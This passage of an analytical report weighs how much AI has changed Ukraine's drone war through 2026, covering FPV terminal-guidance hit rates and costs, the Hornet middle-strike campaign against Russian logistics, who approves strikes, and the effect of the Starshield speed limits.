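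David Kirichenko (2025), an analyst at the Henry Jackson Society in London, gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80% but does not say who measured it or how. His starting range matches CSIS's range for skilled pilots, and his end point matches the top of its range for guided drones, so this is probably not a separate measurement.

The most useful number comes from soldiers who had bought the module. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, relays a November 2025 *Le Monde* report on two units. In one unit's tests, all of the first ten launches hit. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade said roughly half of the first 20 strikes in combat succeeded. That is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on both the 20% and the 80% hit rates in Azhnyuk's comparison. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of ten or fewer hits would be about one in 400, as would the chance of ten or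 more if the true rate were 20%. The crews were new to the system and may have improved since. Nobody reported how often they hit without it.

### What a module could have saved

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the fullest public count of ordinary FPV flights. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Counting a launch as a success only if the drone reached the right target and its charge exploded, Jajcay found that 43% succeeded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

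Those losses set a rough limit on how much guidance could have helped his team. A module that saved all of those drones would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 43% to 80%, and one that saved half would have raised it to about 62%. The lower figure is more realistic, because a module cannot save a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen a target. A reported hit rate of 80% is therefore possible, but it would take nearly perfect performance if it counts every launch rather than only the drones that locked on.

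Jajcay also described failures that no guidance software can fix. A quarter of the drones had faults that kept them on the ground, and in about 10% of sorties the drone hit but the warhead did not explode. When he included missions that his team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference, the success rate fell to between 20% and 30%. Most sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. A sortie cost about $500, and a mortar shell less than $100. Greater accuracy would not have helped much with that, because commanders were using the drones for jobs that cheaper weapons could do.

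Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, answers that Jajcay was right at the time but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. That claim is stronger than the 2025 evidence supports, but guidance has clearly made some previously impossible attacks possible. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade told Pavlov and Hunder that without it he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away.

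### The complaints of 2025

*Robot war is delayed*, by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, quotes a manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" in May 2025. He said that many drones already had it and that it worked "somehow", but that it had not changed the course of the war. Brave1 told the same reporters that guidance modules were in use and that the state was buying them, but that they had poor cameras, could not aim at a particular point on a tank, and were difficult to fit to finished drones. One operator thought guidance did little against jamming but used it because it helped when the drone dropped below the radio horizon.

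Developers of a rival module, the VGI-9, blamed the competition. They said more than 40 Ukrainian teams were writing guidance software, and many showed it to soldiers too early. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that interest in AI guidance had already collapsed once, between March and June 2024, after one company sold cheap kits without any training.

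The complaints continued into September 2025. A pilot in the 110th brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw" and lost track of vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful when a target was already burning.

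Late that year, in an interview with Jacobsen published as *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, Bendett relayed Ukrainian operators' concerns about AI-enabled drones in general. He said the drones do not always adapt quickly to even small, rapid changes on the battlefield, and that human intuition often does better. Terminal guidance is less exposed to this problem than a drone that chooses its own targets, because it works alone for only a few seconds, but it still fails in this way when it loses track of a truck on rough ground.

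It is hard to establish whether the newer modules have fixed these faults. Official figures from 2026 mostly measure adoption. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front and that over 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI drones. Azhnyuk told the same publication that the industry needed standard benchmarks for how AI drones perform in battle, which suggests that his company has no agreed way to prove an 80% hit rate.

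### Is a large saving incremental?

Even a mediocre module can be a good purchase. Suppose a drone costs $350 and hits on 20% of launches, and a module adds $70. These inputs are illustrative. Both prices are among those reported, and the 80% is Azhnyuk's figure.

| Drone | Hit rate per launch | Launches per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350, no module | 20% | 5 | $1,750 |
| $420, with module | 24% | 4.2 | $1,750 |
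| $420, with module | 40% | 2.5 | $1,050 |
| $420, with module | 80% | 1.25 | $525 |

The $70 module adds a fifth to the price, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by more than a fifth, to above 24%. If the module cost $150, the hit rate would have to exceed about 29%. A team as good as Jajcay's, starting at 43%, would need to pass 52% with the $70 module. Saving crew time may matter more than saving money, because pilots are scarce and every launch risks giving away their position.

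If the hit rate of every Ukrainian FPV drone rose from 20% to 80%, the fourfold increase would exceed the growth in drone production planned between 2024 and 2026, which is a little more than threefold. That would be more than an incremental change. But in mid-2026 many drones still flew without a module. If one in ten had one, and those drones hit 80% of the time, the average for the whole fleet would rise only from 20% to 26%. If guidance only doubled their hit rate, the average would be 22%. Brave1's head of AI, Max Makarchuk, said in September 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, so some of the gain from guidance may only make up for better Russian jamming and camouflage.

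A better hit rate is not enough to meet Zagorodnyuk's standard, which also requires new ways of operating and lasting changes in organization. The most likely way for guidance modules to bring about such changes is by shortening training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas Jajcay put the standard pilot course at about five weeks. An army that could give FPV drones to ordinary infantry would not need to organize itself around specialist crews. However, the chief engineer of the drone maker General Cherry told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that guidance demands extra skills from pilots. He is probably right as long as someone has to fly the drone to within sight of the target.

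### The first step toward fuller autonomy

Azhnyuk replies that the sceptics are judging the first of five steps. After terminal guidance, his company plans drones that drop bombs automatically, search for and destroy targets, navigate without satellites, and take off and land automatically. He compares the result to a grenade that any soldier with basic skills could use, and thinks full autonomy could multiply the strength of Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". The company launched a product for the second step, the TFL-2, in 2025. It calculates when to release a bomb and then returns control to the pilot, who can fly the drone home and use it again.

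The argument has some force, because the modules put cameras and computers on large numbers of drones and give developers steady feedback from combat. But the third step is different in kind, because terminal guidance leaves the hardest judgment to a person. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software could tell a tank from a human but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Azhnyuk himself said then that full autonomy was feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was still far off. His company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years.

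He also has a lot to gain if people believe him. He runs The Fourth Law and a sister company, Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras for FPV drones. Both companies also build the drones. The American technology group Axon has invested in The Fourth Law, according to Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions*. Bondar suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. His forecast could still be right, but he sells the product that his hit rates and roadmap describe.

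### AI that never leaves the ground

Besides the software on its drones, Ukraine uses AI to decide where to send drones and what else to shoot at, which an assessment based on drones alone leaves out. Ukraine's main battlefield system, Delta, is cloud software that combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units into a shared picture of the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one part of Delta, called Vezha, collects live drone video. An AI program called Avengers looks for targets in that video, and Vezha can then pass them to strike units. Those units may attack with artillery or with drones that have no AI on board, so a count of AI weapons would not include the hit.

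Tsvok told The Strategist that the AI in Vezha detects about 70% of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target. He did not give the false-alarm rate or explain how the missed 30% was measured. Speed matters because there is so much video. By December 2024 a separate Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to Kirichenko, far more than analysts could watch.

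In 2025, Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, thought that AI was most useful for sorting data and that weapons truly driven by AI remained limited. If he was right, AI's largest contribution in that period was also the hardest to measure, because faster detection shows up only indirectly, in strikes that crews would otherwise have made later or not at all.

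## The Hornet campaign of 2026 and what AI contributed to it

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine began attacking Russian supply trucks far behind the front with the Hornet, a cheap American drone that can find vehicles by itself. Attacks at this depth, roughly 20 to 200 kilometers behind the front, are called middle strikes. The campaign is the best counterexample to the claim that AI has mattered only marginally, because Ukraine used thousands of the drones and Russian logistics visibly suffered. But several other things turned in Ukraine's favor in the same months.

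### The drone and its maker

The Hornet is a fixed-wing, one-way attack drone with a five-kilogram warhead. The Kyiv Independent puts its price at about $5,000, slightly below the CSIS figure, compared with around $68,000 for a Lancet of similar range and warhead size. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the drone. Earlier reports call the company Swift Beat or Project Eagle.

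Published ranges for the Hornet vary from 50 to 250 kilometers, mostly because Ukrainian units rebuilt the drone. An officer of the First Corps Azov, which says it devised the campaign, explained the changes in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The basic Hornet reaches 50 kilometers. In early winter his corps began testing a version with a Starlink terminal and a modified engine, and by January or February 2026 it was using that version in combat. He said the corps could now hit targets up to 250 kilometers away.

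The most detailed public description of the software comes from a Russian engineer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). By his account, the drone navigates without its current coordinates, using only its launch point and the direction and distance to fly. When it reaches the chosen road, it turns to follow it and switches on recognition software, which searches for the types of object stored in its database. Its final approach to a target resembles that of an FPV drone with a guidance module, but no pilot has to spot the target first.

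### Who approves the strike

The sources agree that the software finds targets, but they disagree about what a person still has to do. *Middle-strike operations* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the last few kilometers of the drones' flight. Rozouvan's report for the defense publisher Janes, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026), relies on an unnamed defense source.

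| Account | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Azov officer, in TWZ | Can recognize a target and attack it unaided | Decides on every strike, as a matter of policy |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Scans the terrain and identifies targets independently | Not stated |
| Kyiv Independent | Can engage targets "semi-autonomously" | Not stated |
| Defense source, in Rozouvan | Provided guidance and targeting in most Hornet strikes | Not stated |
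| Kuzyakin, in Lenta.ru | Follows a preset route and looks for listed object types | Uses Starlink to "peek" at the drone's work |

Most of these accounts are compatible if the officer was describing a rule and the others were describing a capability. He himself said the whole process could run without a human if necessary. The rule is also national policy, but nobody has published how often units depart from it. The Janes source said most strikes used AI targeting, which does not show how many of those strikes a person approved.

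### Scale and effects

The same source told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, at a cost of some $50 million in total. Russian trackers had counted only about 4,000 Lancet strikes in nearly four years, although the Hornet figure includes drones that did not hit a target. Janes described the targets as "inside Russia", but most of the documented attacks on roads took place in occupied Ukraine.

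President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 5 May that Ukraine was carrying out twice as many middle strikes as in March and four times as many as in February. His figures cover every type of drone.

The Azov officer explained that trucks deep in the rear make better targets than vehicles near the front. Close to the fighting, supplies move in backpacks and cars, and destroying a car might deprive the enemy of 40 liters of fuel. A tanker farther back carries several tons. Russia also has a larger area to protect farther from the front, so its defenses there are thinner.

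Russia changed its logistics in response. Dmytro Putiata, the Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that depots and command posts had moved from 60–80 kilometers behind the front to 100–120, and in some cases back into Russia, and that some Russian units had cut their diesel use by up to 20%. Putiata is hardly neutral, but evidence also came from the Russian side. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on the main highway to Crimea. A Russian war correspondent predicted that logistics would collapse within months unless Russia acted urgently.

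In *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (25 May 2026), the Institute for the Study of War judged that a new phase of the war might be starting. Ukraine was using armored vehicles in places where Russian drones had made that impossible a year earlier, and in March some had got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. But the institute said that neither army could yet carry out large-scale maneuver, and it expected Russia to develop countermeasures eventually.

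### From May to December

Two days after that report, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "logistics lockdown" to expand the campaign, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mid-range frontline drone attacks limit Russian logistics, ISW reports* (2026). Russia first responded with simple countermeasures, hanging nets over roads far behind the front and posting men with shotguns every 50 meters along critical stretches. Trucks appeared with white zebra stripes or swirls, apparently to confuse recognition software. The Azov officer said none of this worked yet, but that Russia might find an effective tactic within a month or so.

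By September the campaign had dropped out of the headlines, but it continued. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) reported that middle-strike drones were still wearing down Russian forces in the south despite Russian efforts to adapt. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) found that they were still effective in some of the heaviest fighting. The campaign had a lasting effect, but a much smaller one than the predicted collapse.

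Over the summer Ukraine had also retaken 277 square kilometers around Lyman. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* names the disruption of Russian logistics by satellite-linked drones as a key factor. The outlet is Ukrainian state-backed, and the article does not separate the Hornet's contribution from that of other drones.

In November, Russia used a new interceptor, the Upyr-PVO, in combat for the first time, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026). It was defending against long-range drones, but Russian bloggers had also demanded interceptors against the Hornet. At the end of the month, *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that middle strikes were still increasing. The most spectacular blow to Crimea's supply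 lines, however, came from a cruise missile, which brought down the arch of the Kerch road bridge in mid-November (Belderson, *The Under Reported War Issue 57*, 2026).

### What else changed in 2026

Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, explained Ukraine's advantage in May by citing Russia's loss of Starlink, better Ukrainian tactics and Russia's mistakes in expanding its own drone forces. He was discussing drones of every range, and he did not present AI as a main factor. He added that Russian tactics depend on having many more men, an advantage that heavy losses were reducing.

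SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink on 1 February. Lee called the loss truly game changing, because Russia has no comparable service that is cheap, fast and almost impossible to jam. Russian drone crews had to use more conspicuous antennas, which made the crews easier to find and kill. The Institute for the Study of War gives the cutoff less weight and treats it as a catalyst. Ukraine had planned its winter counterattacks well beforehand and had begun them by 29 January.

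The institute's own explanation begins with earlier developments. Ukraine had been hunting the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's best drone unit, since August 2025 and systematically attacking air defenses since late that year. It had also introduced corps headquarters, which can plan larger operations than brigades can. Russia's monthly losses had reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December 2025. In the first three months of 2026, Russia signed up about 940 contract soldiers a day but needed at least 1,100.

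Russia gained an average of 2.9 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year before, not counting areas that its soldiers had merely infiltrated. The Hornet can explain little of the slowdown that winter, because Azov's long-range Hornets were only entering service then and attacks on the main southern highways did not begin in earnest until May. It explains what happened on the roads that month much better.

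Even there, part of the effect came from using more weapons. Ukraine's defense ministry had contracted for five times as many middle-strike systems as in the previous year, roughly matching the growth in strikes. Low prices made this increase possible. The Azov officer said that earlier middle-strike tactics relied on expensive, scarce weapons that the corps did not have. With $5,000 drones, it could divide the roads among its units and send drones out every day to look for traffic.

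Human pilots control some of the drones doing this work for the whole flight. The Zozulia, a petrol-engined drone the size of a small car, takes off from a catapult in southern Ukraine, and a pilot who may be anywhere in the country flies it over satellite internet. Pilots also fly a version of the FP-2 remotely at similar depths. Its 107-kilogram warhead can destroy or disable any Russian armored vehicle. Farrell watched Zozulia crews at work, but he credits the Hornet with having "really opened up the Russian rear". The Hornet also carries Starlink, so his judgment doesn't show which of its features was responsible.

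### When the satellite link slowed down

In October 2026 a new speed limit on satellite terminals happened to come close to separating the two. Ukraine's attack drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Early on 14 October, operators found that terminals lost their connection above 60 kilometers an hour, though they had previously worked at nearly 470. By evening the limit was 161. UNITED24 Media reports that successful strikes fell significantly that day, especially against supply routes and vehicles. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, also said the limit had disrupted missions.

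Most fixed-wing attack drones have to fly faster than 60 kilometers an hour, so the limit effectively cut their link for most of that day. Fully autonomous drones should have kept hitting trucks. The drop suggests that in October 2026 people were still approving targets over the link, or flying many of the drones themselves. But this evidence covers only one day, and UNITED24 Media gives no strike counts. Units may also have grounded their drones until they understood the fault, in which case the drop has little to do with autonomy.

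Normal service returned on 24 October, but in November Zelensky said the 161-kilometer limit was back along the entire front, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relayed a report that all missions using the service had failed after three days. Her examples are crews hunting Russian attack drones, some jet-powered, so the report is weaker evidence about the Hornet. Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the operation around Lyman, had said the October changes affected military operations only briefly, according to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*.

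### The advocates' case

In August 2025, before the campaign began, Schmidt and Greg Grant argued in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI would be the key to victory in Ukraine. The Hornet's record since then is better evidence for that view than anything available when they wrote. But Schmidt founded the company that makes the Hornet, so he has a direct interest in persuading armies that he is right.

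David Axe, a journalist with no such stake, calls the AI guidance added to FPV drones a year earlier helpful, but thinks AI-assisted middle-strike drones such as the Hornet "may prove to be a decisive development". Ukraine builds only tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, compared with millions of FPVs, so each one would need to have a far greater effect than an FPV. That is plausible for strikes on fuel tankers, given how much fuel each tanker carries.

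In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes an argument that does not depend on any one weapon (Kasapoglu, 2026). He describes "hyperwar", in which AI, sensors and software shorten the cycle of observing, deciding and acting until an enemy can no longer keep up. His argument covers the networks that connect weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and he writes that humans "remain central". His account of Ukraine's sea drones, one of the country's clearest successes, even supports the claim that AI has not revolutionized warfare. He credits their success to satellite links, which kept a person in control and got the boats into combat sooner than full autonomy could have.

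Russian military bloggers also gave the Hornet's AI and Starlink much of the credit, and complained that jamming did not work against the Hornet. They have no reason to advertise an American product, but they may find it easier to blame a defeat on a powerful new weapon than on bad planning.

AI probably helped less with resisting jamming than with other tasks. Starlink is already very hard to jam, and the Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of Russia's defense against drones. He put more weight on AI's help with navigation and identification, and on being able to launch several drones at once.

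If each of the 110 daily flights lasted three hours, AI could save up to 330 hours of piloting a day, the work of about 41 people on eight-hour shifts. Ukraine has thousands of drone crews, so it could have found those pilots. At this volume AI was therefore more a convenience than a necessity, unless it also spots trucks that a tired person would miss. That may be its real advantage, but showing this would require comparing hit rates with and without the software. The saving in pilots would matter much more with ten times as many drones.

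### Whether preset algorithms count as AI

Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone maker, presented his description of the Hornet as a debunking. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti in October that the Hornet has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. Earlier that month he had said that European and NATO drones contained no particular breakthroughs. He has an obvious interest in playing down a rival's weapon that Russia had struggled to stop for months.

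His technical account may still be right. Flying a set distance in a set direction is an old technique that needs no AI. Recognition is different, because software that finds trucks in video has usually learned what they look like from thousands of example images. Engineers then fix the trained program and its list of target types before the flight. Nearly all machine vision in use is "preset" in this sense, so the term does not show that the Hornet lacks AI.

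The word does count against grander descriptions. A program that searches for listed types of vehicle does not understand the battle, and recognizing a fuel truck does not establish whether it belongs to an army. Civilian trucks use the same highways, so Ukraine has a practical reason to keep a person in charge of the decision.

Kuzyakin also undercut his own argument. He said on 22 October that Ukraine fits Starlink to the drones only to watch them work. If so, the software is finding and attacking trucks on its own, which would be more autonomy than the Azov officer admits to using.

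Emil Kastehelmi of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird doubts the campaign's effect rather than its technology. He said in *Ukrainian mid-range strikes deal double blow to Russia's war effort*, a Reuters analysis published by Aaj, that mid-range strikes may not change the course of the war but that Russia has to adapt to them. He also thought the strikes had not yet peaked.

### Zelensky's warning

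In September 2026 Zelensky told the United Nations that AI, and not only humans, might begin making battlefield decisions as early as the following year, and that the war should end before that happened. The warning implies that he thought humans were still making those decisions after a summer in which Ukraine had used 10,000 Hornets. His call for a quick peace also gave him a reason to stress the danger.

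RBC-Ukraine put the warning to Ukrainian specialists in October. An association of arms makers replied that AI was already used daily for target recognition, navigation without satellites and controlling swarms, but that in most systems a commander or operator still made the final decision to fire. Serhii Honcharov, executive director of NAUDI, a separate defense industry association, thought the battlefield could change greatly in three months, let alone a year. A soldier interviewed that month by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, said that from a kilometer away the software marks a target the pilot might not see.

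Danylo Tsvok of the defense ministry's AI center had said in June that AI systems could eventually make decisions faster than people can approve them, so that human control would slow an army down (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI developer Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine that a drone that navigates and recognizes targets on board depends much less on a constant link to its operator. A week later the Starshield limits gave Ukraine a strong reason to want such drones, because an operator who approves every strike needs a link to the drone, and for middle strikes that link often runs through an American satellite network.
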